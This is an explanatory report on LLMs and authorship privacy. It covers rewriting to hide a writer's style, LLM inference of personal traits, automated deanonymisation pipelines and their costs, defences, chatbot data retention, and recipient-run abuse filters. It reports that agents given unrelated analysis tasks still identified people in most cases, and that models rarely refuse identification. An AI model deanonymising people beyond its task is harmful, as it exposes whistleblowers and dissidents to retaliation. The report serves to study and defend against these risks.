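### Rewriting with large language models

LLMs can rewrite a whole text fluently, without the broken grammar that earlier tools produced. Most of the recent work is on hiding who wrote a text, not the author's gender or age, so its results don't apply directly to trait profiling, but they are relevant to the planner's problem.

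In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025) used two LLMs to paraphrase posts by 25 people to hide who wrote them. They had trained a separate classifier to recognise each person's writing. The classifiers' average F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.63 after GPT-4 rewrote the posts, and to 0.50 after the much smaller Llama 3.1 did. They did not measure how well either model preserved the meaning, so Llama may just have changed it more.

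The scores behind these averages varied widely between writers. With GPT-4, one film reviewer's score fell from 0.99 to 0.01, while another's fell only from 1.00 to 0.98. Shokri and colleagues then found each writer's most revealing habit, such as a fondness for dashes, and told the model to change it. GPT-4's average score for the film reviewers improved from 0.67 to 0.61, but the scores of the two most recognisable reviewers stayed at 0.98 or above. A tool could warn such writers that it isn't working for them.

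*I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, small enough to run on a phone. The model takes five samples of someone's writing and describes the writer's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. It then rewrites each text to suppress those habits. The table gives the F1 score, out of 100, of a classifier identifying the author from among ten bloggers or nine online reviewers. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower figures mean smoother prose.

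| Method | F1, blogs | F1, reviews | Perplexity, blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 66 | 77 | 41 |
| Ordinary paraphrase by the same LLM | 37 | 29 | 56 |
| Instruction to write in a neutral style | 24 | 23 | 42 |
| Rewriting guided by a style profile | 26 | 21 | 42 |
| ALISON, which replaces revealing phrases | 30 | 30 | 368 |
| Strict differential privacy | 7 | 23 | 8,770 |

Differential privacy hid the bloggers best but made their text unreadable. Among the readable options, a plain instruction to use a neutral style worked about as well as supplying a profile. Khan and colleagues found that the profile helped preserve the content of blogs, but the instruction did slightly better on reviews by their own measures of meaning. The instruction is the sensible place for a developer to start, since it needs no samples of the user's writing.

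The choice of model mattered more than the profile. With a different small model, MiniCPM3, guided rewriting reduced the F1 scores only to 49 and 48. Its rewrites stayed closer to the original wording.

Even the fluent rewrites lost some meaning. One blogger's "interesting article on human stupidity" became "an intriguing piece about human behavior patterns". The same softening could turn the planner's complaint about unsafe hours into a remark about scheduling. The rewritten reviews also had a perplexity of 53, compared with 99 for the originals, so their wording was more predictable than that of real people's reviews. Text with a good fluency score could therefore stand out.

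The risk that a rewritten text identifies its author may depend more on how much of the author's style it keeps than on which method produced it. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) reports that the features that make a paraphrase sound like its author are the same ones that identify the author, so a user who wants to stay hidden has to accept sounding less like themselves. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) also suggests that risk depends on how much style is kept. On two collections of online posts where the rewriting methods kept similar amounts of style, all of them carried similar risk except one based on differential privacy.

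### Attackers who adapt and attackers who read everything

An attacker can run the same tool on texts by known authors and train a classifier on the results. Gröndahl (2019) described this as a problem for all the style-changing techniques of the time, and found that adding randomness to the rewriting helped. When Khan and colleagues retrained their classifier on rewritten reviews, its F1 score was 35, compared with 21 for a classifier trained only on originals. The tool still gave considerable protection, but testing it without retraining the classifier would have overstated how much.

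*Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) found that LLMs were generally better at hiding a writer's style than at imitating it. But when models alternated between the two tasks over several rounds, parts of the original style gradually came back.

An attacker who analyses many posts by the same writer together is probably a greater danger. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an experiment on unmodified Reddit comments in which a classifier's top eight candidates included the true author 2% of the time when given one comment and 93% of the time when given 16. A tool that rewrites each post separately can leave the same faint habit in all of them.

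Their own method therefore chooses the rewrites for an account together. It generates several versions of each post, discards the half closest in style to the original, and divides the account's posts into two groups. For each candidate *c*, it then calculates

*L*(*c*) = α × (similarity between the account's two groups) − (1 − α) × (similarity to the nearest other accounts),

where α sets the balance between the two terms. It looks for candidates with a low *L*, which make the account's own posts harder to link and also closer to what other people write. Ma and colleagues report that this made accounts harder to link as the number of posts grew, including in tests where the attacker had the same person's writing in another genre.

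The method suits someone who is about to release many texts at once, but the planner publishes one post at a time and can't change what is already online. Her tool could still compare several versions of each new draft with her earlier posts and work emails, and pick one that resembles neither. It could use posts from the public forum as the writing of "other people".

She could also use the attackers' technique as a test. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an LLM agent that combines measurements of style with reasoning to identify who wrote news articles. They then turned its reasoning into instructions for rewriting the text. The agent serves the same purpose as Emmery's substitute model, but it can also explain in words what gave the author away.

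### What a developer should build now

The best current starting point is a small open LLM that runs on the user's own device, writes several neutral versions of each post with some randomness, and chooses among them by considering the whole account. The writer should make the final choice, because no automatic score reliably detects when a complaint has become milder. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) describes a more elaborate local system that combines translation through several languages, imitation of invented personas by a 9-billion-parameter model, and line-by-line paraphrase. Each extra step may change the meaning, so a developer should add one only if tests show that it hides more of the writer's style or traits.

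Even a good version of the tool would probably fail the planner's first requirement, that the company pick her out of 12 colleagues no more than about 8% of the time. Khan and colleagues' retrained classifier still had an F1 score of 35 with nine candidates. Random guessing among nine equally frequent writers would be right only about 11% of the time, though F1 and the share of correct guesses are different measures. The tool would make identification less certain, but that may not protect her from an employer that can act on suspicion alone.

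To hide traits such as gender, a developer should keep the word-replacement method alongside the LLM. An LLM told to rewrite a sentence about a pedicure in a neutral style while preserving its meaning may change the tone and punctuation but still mention a husband. Word replacement can change "husband" to "partner", but only the writer can decide whether that is close enough.

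## Protecting people from identification and surveillance through their text

Rewriting a post to disguise the writer's style leaves its facts in place, and these may be enough to identify the writer. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a forum user who complains about always having to wait at one intersection to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the user came from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. Even a perfect disguise of the user's style would leave this clue in, because the complaint is about the hook turn.

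### Inferring traits from what people say

Staab and colleagues tested nine LLMs on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers had read the profiles and labelled up to eight attributes for each, including age, location, occupation and income. From the comments alone, GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy was highest for sex (98%) and lowest for income (63%). GPT-4 needed no training examples, whereas the gender profiler that Emmery and colleagues built in a day had to learn from thousands of labelled users. Staab and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as human readers.

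The researchers inferred the labels from the posts, without confirmation from the users, and left uncertain labels out of the test. The 85.5% therefore means that GPT-4 usually agrees with a careful reader when the posts contain enough clues to infer a trait, not that it can work out 85% of any stranger's traits.

Masking software, which replaces names, places, dates and similar items with asterisks, gave limited protection. After Microsoft's Azure tool removed the place names it recognised, GPT-4 still guessed the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Masking lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points on the easiest cases, where users had often stated the attribute outright, but by only 8 points on the hardest.

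Later work has extended the method to agents. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports accuracies of at least 85% for a group of LLM agents that profile Reddit users. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models guessed gender mainly from people's names. GPT models were less accurate about women's age and socioeconomic status than about men's, and one Llama-based system never classified anyone as a woman.

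### From traits to a name

Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous account or text to a real person, or to another account of the same person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated it in four stages:

1. Extract. An LLM reads someone's posts and summarises details that could help identify them, such as jobs, interests and places.
2. Search. Software compares the summary with summaries of many other people and finds the most similar ones.
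3. Reason. An LLM examines the closest candidates and picks the likeliest, or none.
4. Calibrate. The system scores its confidence in each match, so that an attacker can discard the weak ones.

The last stage involves a trade-off between precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that it finds. An attacker who wants few mistakes keeps only the most confident matches, so they find fewer people.

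Researchers can't easily check a guess about a really anonymous person, and unmasking people for a test would be unethical. Lermen and colleagues avoided both problems in two ways. They took people who had openly linked their accounts, removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and tested whether the system could reconnect the accounts. They also split individual Reddit users' histories in two and treated the parts as separate accounts.

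| Task | People to match | Result | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the real names of users of Hacker News, a technology forum | 338 | 67% recall at 90% precision | Not tested |
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987, among about 89,000 accounts | 45.1% recall at 99% precision | 0.1% |
| Match Reddit users' posts in a general film forum to their posts in specialist ones | 9,781 | 2.8% recall at 99% precision | 0% |
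| Match Reddit users' posts from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000, among 10,000 profiles | About a third at 99% precision | Close to 0% |

In the first experiment, an LLM agent received a summary of each user's posts and searched the web by itself, without the four-stage system. It correctly named 226 of the 338 users, named the wrong person for 25, and abstained in nearly all the other cases. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

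The older method adapts a well-known attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It compares structured data, such as ratings or job titles, so it can't use most of what people write in a forum. In the LinkedIn experiment, the search stage alone reached 4.4% recall at 99% precision, and adding the reasoning stage raised that recall to 45.1%.

Most people who use a pseudonym would be harder to identify than the people in these experiments. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address in their forum profile isn't trying to hide, and has probably written freely about employers and projects. The researchers' clean-up for the first experiment also left in institutions, interests and the names of people the user knew. Both parts of a split Reddit history come from one account, whereas someone with a secret account may discuss different things there. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge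 these biases and say their recall figures may be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real use, since a well-calibrated system can abstain when it has little evidence.

Even if that is right, precision also depends on how many of the attacker's targets can be found at all. Let π be the share of targets who have a match among the candidates. Let *T* be the share of those people whom the system matches correctly and *F* the share whom it matches to someone else. Let *N* be the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. Then

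precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*F* + (1 − π)*N*).

Suppose *T* is 45%, while *F* and *N* are both 0.5%. If every target has a match, precision is 99%. If only one target in 100 does, precision falls to 47%, so more than half of the system's matches are wrong. An attacker who acted on all of them would accuse many innocent people, but could reduce the errors by accepting only matches with higher confidence. When Lermen and colleagues simulated a search in which one target in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find about 9% of the findable users at 90% precision.

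### Replications and lower estimates

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with LLM agents. They report that GPT-5, given only two of a person's film ratings, found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method. Claude 4.5 did worse than the original method, at 53%. When they gave agents analysis tasks that never mentioned identifying anyone, Claude 4.5 still linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

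In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used LLMs to write 822 interviews based on facts about real people who had described themselves on Reddit, so the text was realistic and the correct identities were known. The best five of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, named the right person in 15% to 28% without web access, using only what they had learned in training.

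These people also had public web pages, which made them easy targets. Wen and Li got a much lower figure from 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. They could verify matches for 43 interviewees, or 3.4%. This probably understates the risk somewhat, because an attacker may correctly identify someone without being able to verify it. People with a public record of their work face a higher risk than average. Lermen and colleagues judged that their agent had identified nine of 33 scientists in the same collection who talked about their past research.

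A single text can be enough to identify some writers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that people can identify authors just by prompting publicly available models. With more reasoning effort, the models could name authors they were barely familiar with.

### States

Lermen and colleagues warn that states could use the technique against dissidents, journalists and activists. At $1 to $4 a profile, a government could investigate 100,000 accounts for $100,000 to $400,000. If the error rate from the researchers' Hacker News experiment held, the government would also attribute about 7,400 of them to the wrong people. The number could well be higher, because the test profiles were easy to identify.

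These experiments show what a state could do, but they don't document any state doing it. There is some evidence of commercial use. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 press report that businesses were already using LLMs to categorise people by their posts.

An AI company can forbid governments to use its models for domestic surveillance, but the ban protects people only to the extent that governments need that company's models. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's test used open-weight models, which a government can run on its own computers without anyone's permission. A ban may still slow down an agency that has no staff to run such models or that wants the strongest model available.

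States can also obtain private conversations from the companies that store them, and rewriting public posts does not prevent this. Mireshghallah and Li point out that national security letters and police requests can make a provider keep a user's data for longer, and that the user may never find out.

### Employers

An employer has a shorter list of suspects than a government. In Lermen and colleagues' LinkedIn experiment, the system found 68% of people at 90% precision among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The shift planner's company has only a dozen suspects, and it has rosters and meeting records that no outsider could search. None of these experiments gave an attacker such internal records, so their results may understate what an employer could do.

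People can also expose themselves to an employer without posting anything. The interviews Anthropic published covered how professionals use AI at work, and a manager who recognised an employee might learn about shortcuts the employee had kept quiet. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* raises a similar worry about anonymous peer reviewers, since an author whose paper they rejected could retaliate.

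If the planner drafts her complaint in an AI assistant that her company pays for, the company may be able to read the draft. A personal account on her own phone avoids that, but then the assistant's provider has the text.

### The provider that stores the conversation

A chatbot's provider often has the user's email address or payment details, so it doesn't need to deanonymise them. The user's privacy depends more on how long the provider keeps conversations and what it does with them. Mireshghallah and Li compared the rules that four companies applied to consumers in autumn 2025.

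| Company | Training on conversations | Retention and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user opted out | Five years, or 30 days for users who opted out |
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opted out | Normally up to 30 days after the user deleted a conversation |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes on free plans | 18 months by default; three years for conversations that human reviewers had seen, even if the user deleted them |
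| xAI (Grok) | Yes, unless the user opted out | No way to remove data from models already trained on it |

Each company had exceptions. If a user clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI reserved the right to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out. Anthropic kept conversations with such feedback for up to ten years, and prompts that its safety filters had flagged for up to two. For part of 2025, a court order in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit required OpenAI to keep consumers' conversations even after users deleted them. Business customers with a zero-retention agreement were exempt.

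The rules also change. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they agreed to it. Anyone who relies on a privacy setting should recheck it from time to time, and should assume that a stored conversation might become public, as more than 370,000 Grok conversations did through shared links.

A provider could use a chatbot to draw information out of people. In the 2023 study, Staab and colleagues simulated this by telling one chatbot to discover a user's location, age and sex during friendly conversation, while a second chatbot played a user who was trying not to reveal them. The first chatbot was right 59% of the time.

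Providers can also store false information about their users. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's flat. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person lacked adequate support in those facts. Describing a flat encourages models to invent details, so this isn't an error rate for careful profiling. But chatbots increasingly retain information about users between conversations, and their stored profiles could contain many traits the users never mentioned.

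### Removing the clues

People are not very good at judging what a text reveals about its writer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans which traits an LLM could infer from short texts, and they did only slightly better than chance. When participants were then told the trait and asked to rewrite the text to hide it, they succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given a simple instruction to do the same, succeeded 50% of the time.

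Participants mostly paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. In a sample of rewrites, paraphrasing hid the trait in 37% of cases, compared with 63% for omitting information, 67% for generalising it and 71% for making it ambiguous. Wang and colleagues picked similar numbers of successes and failures for this sample, so the percentages are useful only for comparing strategies. One participant hid an MBA by changing it to "my degree", while another deleted a phrase about careers but left "MBA" in.

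Tools that strip personal details from prompts have a similar weakness. Rescriber, the browser extension that does this on the user's own computer, blocked the inference in 24% of texts when it replaced details with placeholders and in 12% when it made them more general. These figures cover only the 78% of texts in which it found anything to change. Rescriber is designed to remove details that a user states outright, so the test was rather unfair to it. It can keep a name from reaching a provider, but the provider may still work out the user's job from the rest of the prompt.

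LLM-guided anonymisation is designed to find less obvious clues to a writer's traits. In a method Staab and colleagues published in 2024, one LLM infers these traits and explains which words led to each inference. Another LLM then removes those clues or makes them vaguer. These steps repeat until the first LLM can't infer any more traits or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

Five rounds of guessing and rewriting reduced the accuracy of GPT-4's guesses on 426 Reddit profiles from 86.7% to 41.6%, while Azure's masking tool reduced it only to 66.3%. An LLM that rewrote the text without seeing any guesses did worse after five rounds than the full method did after two. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

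The method hides precise facts better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could identify the writer's city in 1% of cases but the country in 46%. More rounds also removed more meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated how well the texts kept their meaning at 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three. Azure's masked texts scored 0.47 and also protected writers less than the LLM's texts did.

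In the main experiment, GPT-4 was both the guesser and the final judge, and it had no web access. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, ran a harder test with three web-searching attackers. They used 53 of Anthropic's interviews in which an earlier attack had found verifiable evidence of who was speaking. Their own method, AURA, first has a web-searching model look for unusual details that could identify the speaker. It then masks the risky passages, writes several replacements and chooses the one that reveals least. The last column of the table shows how fully an LLM judge could still recover the links between interviewees' backgrounds and what they said.

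| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Microsoft's Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by an LLM, with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87% |
| Staab and colleagues' repeated guessing | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, with its search for unusual details | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Strict differential privacy | 0 | 0% |

AURA gives the best compromise, but the information measure suits researchers who publish interviews better than the planner. A rewrite of her complaint could keep three-quarters of the information and still omit the number of hours she had to work.

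Wen and Li compared further methods on 143 of their invented interviews. The 12 attacker set-ups identified an average of 75% of the speakers in the original texts. Masking names reduced this to 62%, and masking and paraphrasing together reduced it to 46%. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones reduced it to 34%, although some attackers detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False facts are risky for a whistleblower because they may point to a colleague and they make the complaint easy to deny.

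Wen and Li trained a model with 7 billion parameters to mark the passages that successful attacks had relied on. Deleting those passages worked about as well as lying. It removed under 3% of the text and brought the average down to 35%.

### Running the anonymiser at home

Sending a sensitive draft to an online anonymiser exposes it to another provider. Running the anonymiser on the writer's own device would avoid this, but it requires a small enough model. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, nearly matched GPT-4, but it is too large for a phone or laptop. Li and colleagues got good results from models of 27 and 35 billion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, these take up about 13.5 and 17.5 GB, which is too much for an ordinary 16 GB laptop with other programs open.

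AURA's search for unusual details is also a problem because it uses the web and, in these experiments, a remote model. When AURA checked only a fixed list of eight traits, the versions using the two open models left 3 to 12 of the 53 interviewees identifiable. Wen and Li's passage-marking model would fit on a laptop, but they have tested it only on the kind of interviews they trained it on. A tool on the planner's phone would therefore probably protect her less than the best published figures suggest.

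Running a model locally protects people more completely from a chatbot's provider. If someone asks a medical question of a model on their own computer, with no internet connection, no company receives the conversation, so no company can store it or be ordered by a court to hand it over. However, small models that can run on a personal computer give worse answers.

### Separate accounts and limits on access

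Using several accounts limits how much an attacker can learn from each one. In the Reddit film experiment, the system found 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more (both at 90% precision). Replacing an account with a new one on the same subjects helps less. In the experiment with a one-year gap, which resembles someone abandoning an account and starting again, the system still matched about a third of users at 99% precision. The planner would do better to use one account only for complaints about work and never mention her hobbies or home town there.

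Deleting old posts doesn't remove copies that others have made. In 2023, Staab and colleagues analysed Reddit comments dating from 2012 to early 2016, which came from a public archive.

Platforms can make it harder to collect new copies of users' posts. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast software can download posts, detecting automated collection and restricting bulk exports, but they didn't measure how well these measures work. Such limits would hinder an attacker who needs to compare thousands of accounts, but would do little against an agent that investigates one person through ordinary web searches. They would also hinder researchers who study abuse.

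AI companies could make their models refuse to identify people, but so far the models seldom refuse. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, the models that refused most often, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, did so for fewer than 2% of documents when used through the API. Wen and Li found that an explicit instruction to protect privacy reduced correct identifications from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found it in its search results. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can block the whole attack, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

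| Defence | Who has to act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out facts or making them more general | The writer | Clues that the writer doesn't notice |
| LLM-guided anonymisation | The writer, with a powerful computer or a provider they trust | Stronger attackers, and readers with inside knowledge |
| Separate accounts | The writer | Subjects and habits that the accounts share |
| Stripping prompts | The user | Traits that the provider can infer from the rest |
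| Running a chatbot locally | The user | Anyone with access to the device |
| Limits on bulk access | The platform | Searches for one person, and existing copies |
| Refusing to identify people | The AI company | Open-weight models |
| Limits on retention and on surveillance | Lawmakers and courts | Weak enforcement, and exceptions for the state itself |

Laws can apply to data that a person no longer controls. The European Union made X delete data that it had unlawfully processed to train Grok between May and August 2024, but only for European users. Its data protection law also covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which is much broader than the names and addresses that masking software looks for. A law against retaliation may matter more to the planner, because it can protect her job even after the company has identified her.

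## Building an abuse filter that the recipient runs

Disguising a text protects its writer only until somebody works out who wrote it. Suppose the shift planner's colleagues discover that she wrote the posts, and some start sending her insults and threats by text message, by email and on the forum. She now needs a way to avoid seeing the abuse on all three channels.

Researchers usually expect a platform to run cyberbullying detection software and send reports to a moderator or another trusted person. Emmery instead proposed a filter that runs at the recipient's end and blocks messages or contacts, much as a spam filter does. Emmery knew of no earlier work that had framed the task this way.

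### What a platform sees and what a recipient sees

A platform has data from its whole network, so it can detect that an account created yesterday has sent the same insult to 40 people. The planner's filter would have access only to what she receives, but it could cover every service she uses, including private conversations. Emmery assumes that much bullying happens in private, where researchers can't study it.

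Some abuse never reaches the victim's inbox. Emmery lists rude messages, repeated harassment and threats, which usually do, but also gossip, the publication of private information and exclusion from a group, which may not. If colleagues spread a rumour about the planner in a group chat she doesn't belong to, her filter can't block it, and only the platform or the group's members can remove it.

A filter that the recipient runs has an advantage in telling bullies from victims. In a conversation that Emmery invented as an example, the victim tells the bully to shut up and a bystander insults the bully. Software that judges each message separately could mistake both replies for bullying. A filter on the victim's device can skip the messages the victim wrote, and the victim can mark the bystander as a friend.

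### Classifiers on unfamiliar platforms

Since people use several services, a recipient's filter has to work on services for which its developer had no data. Emmery, Verhoeven and colleagues (2019), in *Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection*, tested whether bullying classifiers could do this. They trained a simple classifier based on words and short phrases on each of six English collections, and each time tested it on unseen posts from all six. The table gives the results from the version of the paper in Emmery's dissertation. The last column averages over the other bullying test sets, including two that group several posts together.

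| Source of training data | Bullying items | Other items | F1, same source | Average F1, other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask.fm | 5,001 | 89,404 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Formspring | 1,025 | 11,742 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Twitter, from a search for "bully" and "bullying" | 281 | 4,654 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Myspace | 426 | 1,627 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| YouTube | 417 | 3,045 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Twitter, from the live stream | 237 | 5,258 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

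Classifiers trained on data from Ask.fm and Formspring, two question-and-answer sites where people could post anonymously, transferred best to other sites, but even these did much worse there. Emmery considered the Myspace data unfit for studying bullying, because a classifier could score 0.94 on it and still learn almost nothing that helped on other sites.

Training on all six collections together raised the average to 0.56. But the classifier had then learned from every site in the test, so this score doesn't predict how well it would do on a new messaging app.

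The classifiers relied heavily on profanities, which on average made up 63% of the 500 words and phrases that influenced them most. Even the classifier trained on all six collections flagged a harmless tweet from someone about to leave the library and take their "*ss homeeee". It also missed the threat "i will skull drag you across campus", which contains no swear word.

The researchers also trained a classifier on rude comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, without any bullying data. It averaged 0.39 on the bullying test sets, better than any classifier trained on single posts from just one bullying collection. This is good evidence that the bullying collections contain mostly open rudeness. One reason is that researchers often find examples by searching for "bad words", which misses bullying that contains none, as the survey *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media* (2022)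 points out. Rosa, Pereira and colleagues (2019) analysed 22 studies and concluded that misrepresentations of cyberbullying had led to inaccurate systems with little practical use.

A developer looking for a ready-made classifier also has reason to doubt published scores. Emmery and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2018 paper by Agrawal and Awekar that reported high scores for neural networks. Agrawal and Awekar had duplicated bullying posts to balance their data before dividing it into training and test sets, so the bullying posts in the test set also appeared in the training set. When Emmery and colleagues divided the data first, most of the benefit disappeared. Agrawal and Awekar confirmed the problem, but by December 2022 other researchers had cited their paper 271 times.

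### Whole profiles

A single message rarely shows whether someone is being bullied, because bullying is repeated. Emmery and colleagues therefore combined all the messages on each Ask.fm profile, and counted a profile as positive if it contained at least one bullying message. They grouped Formspring posts in fives. On Ask.fm, F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.58, or to 0.63 with a small language model. On Formspring, it rose from 0.45 to 0.76. Swearing made up 11% of the words and phrases that most influenced the classifiers, down from 42%.

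Part of this gain comes from the arithmetic. With precision *P* and recall *R*,

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

If a share *p* of the items are bullying, a filter that flags everything has precision *p* and recall 1, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). About 8% of single Formspring posts were bullying, compared with 43% of the groups, so flagging everything would score 0.15 on single posts and 0.60 on groups. The classifier's 0.76 beats 0.60, but the improvement is smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

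Classifying whole profiles also changes the question from whether a message is abusive to whether a person is being bullied. The planner already knows she is being bullied, so the answer is more useful to a school or platform that wants to find victims and offer help. Finding them means monitoring many people's profiles, which is why Emmery thought such a classifier would need a central system.

A recipient's filter could also use context by judging the last few messages from one sender together. This would pick up repetition and would need only messages the recipient already has. The profile experiments did not test this approach.

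### Simulated bullying and the missing data

Real bullying data is private and scarce, so Emmery and colleagues tried data from a role-playing experiment in which 200 Dutch-speaking teenagers used an isolated social network in groups of six. Each group had a bully, a victim, two people who supported the bully and two who defended the victim. Everyone played an invented character and responded to a post written by the experimenters. The groups produced about 5,000 messages, nearly half of them bullying.

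The researchers tested the simulated data on 363 real messages donated by teenagers who had been bullied. A classifier trained on the small simulated dataset had an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for one trained on more than 79,000 Dutch Ask.fm posts. Because 42% of the donated messages were bullying, flagging every message would have scored 0.59, so the first classifier was slightly better than that baseline and the second was worse. On ordinary Ask.fm posts, the classifier trained on the simulation scored only 0.27.

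Simulations are expensive, and somebody would have to repeat them regularly because insults go out of date. Their advantage is that every participant can consent.

Emmery argues that researchers have treated cyberbullying detection as an industry task, classifying posts for a whole platform, without having industry's data. They have a few hundred or a few thousand public examples, while a platform has private messages, the network of contacts and its users' reports. This explains well why classifiers trained on one site do poorly on another. Moving the filter to the recipient provides context and a person who can correct the filter's mistakes, but it doesn't supply the missing training data, because one person's inbox contains too few examples.

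### Abusers who change their words

Abusers may change their wording to get past a filter. In *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*, Emmery, Kádár and colleagues (2022) imitated this by adapting the earlier word-replacement method for hiding a writer's gender. This time, they did not choose replacements by how well they fooled the classifier being tested. The adapted method usually changed one to three words in each bullying message, producing messages such as "You are a useless teenager and dumb af".

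That classifier, a version of BERT trained on five of the bullying collections, found 54% of the original bullying messages, but only 36% to 44% after language models had replaced words in them. The drop somewhat overstates the classifier's weakness, because some replacements removed the insult or reversed the meaning. But a real abuser could choose words deliberately, and would probably evade the classifier more often than these automatic changes did.

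The researchers then added altered messages to the training data (augmentation). Emmery's dissertation describes the augmentations as "ineffective" for improving classification, but reports that they made classifiers more robust, even against replacement methods not used in training. Both statements are correct because they refer to different tests. The table shows the effect of adding messages that BERT had altered.

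| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on ordinary messages | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Recall on bullying messages altered by other methods | About 40% | About 56% |

A classifier that had simply started flagging more messages could show the same pattern, because the extra false alarms would lower F1. Someone facing a persistent harasser might accept more false alarms to catch reworded insults, but that is a poor trade for someone who rarely receives abuse.

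A developer can do most of the computing once for everybody. Altering about 5,350 bullying messages took two to three hours with each language model on one graphics card, and training the BERT classifiers took up to 31 hours. But checking the test set of more than 8,500 messages took only about five minutes, or nearly 30 messages a second. A phone 30 times slower than the graphics card could still check about one message a second.

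A recipient's filter may also be harder to probe than a platform's. When a platform rejects a post, the abuser learns that the wording failed and can try again, whereas a recipient's filter can hide a message without the sender knowing. This advantage is weaker if the filter is free to download, as Emmery's criteria require, because an abuser can then test messages on a copy. Personal settings would help, since the copy would not behave exactly like the victim's filter.

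### The closure of Perspective API

Many developers have avoided training a classifier by using Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how "toxic" a text is. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service's last day is 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It is not offering direct help with moving to another service.

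According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and publishers such as the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. On a support page of Discourse, a forum software company, one forum operator wrote that the community had no other toxicity tool. Another asked whether to switch to general LLMs, as forums had already done for spam, and was told to do so.

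Researchers depend on the service too. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. They have released the service's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare new classifiers with those scores, although nobody outside Google will be able to use it to score new text.

Perspective had problems even before Jigsaw announced that the service would close. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an abuser could have evaded it by putting an insult after a long harmless introduction.

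A filter stored on the recipient's device would avoid some of these problems. It would keep working if its maker lost interest, change only when the recipient updated it, and send no private messages to Google. But it would miss new slang unless somebody maintained it.

### Using an LLM with personal rules

The open alternatives to Perspective have drawbacks. Detoxify can run locally, but it was trained on data that Jigsaw published and supports only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but it has 13 fixed categories and OpenAI can change the model behind it, so a filter built on it would still depend on a company.

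Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that anyone can download. They read a written policy along with each message and judge whether the message breaks it. Hartmann and colleagues see this as a risk for research, because whoever writes the policy decides what counts as toxic, and people seldom keep careful track of changes to it. In a personal filter, that control is an advantage. The planner could write: "Hide threats, and hide anything telling me to resign. Don't hide swearing from my brother."

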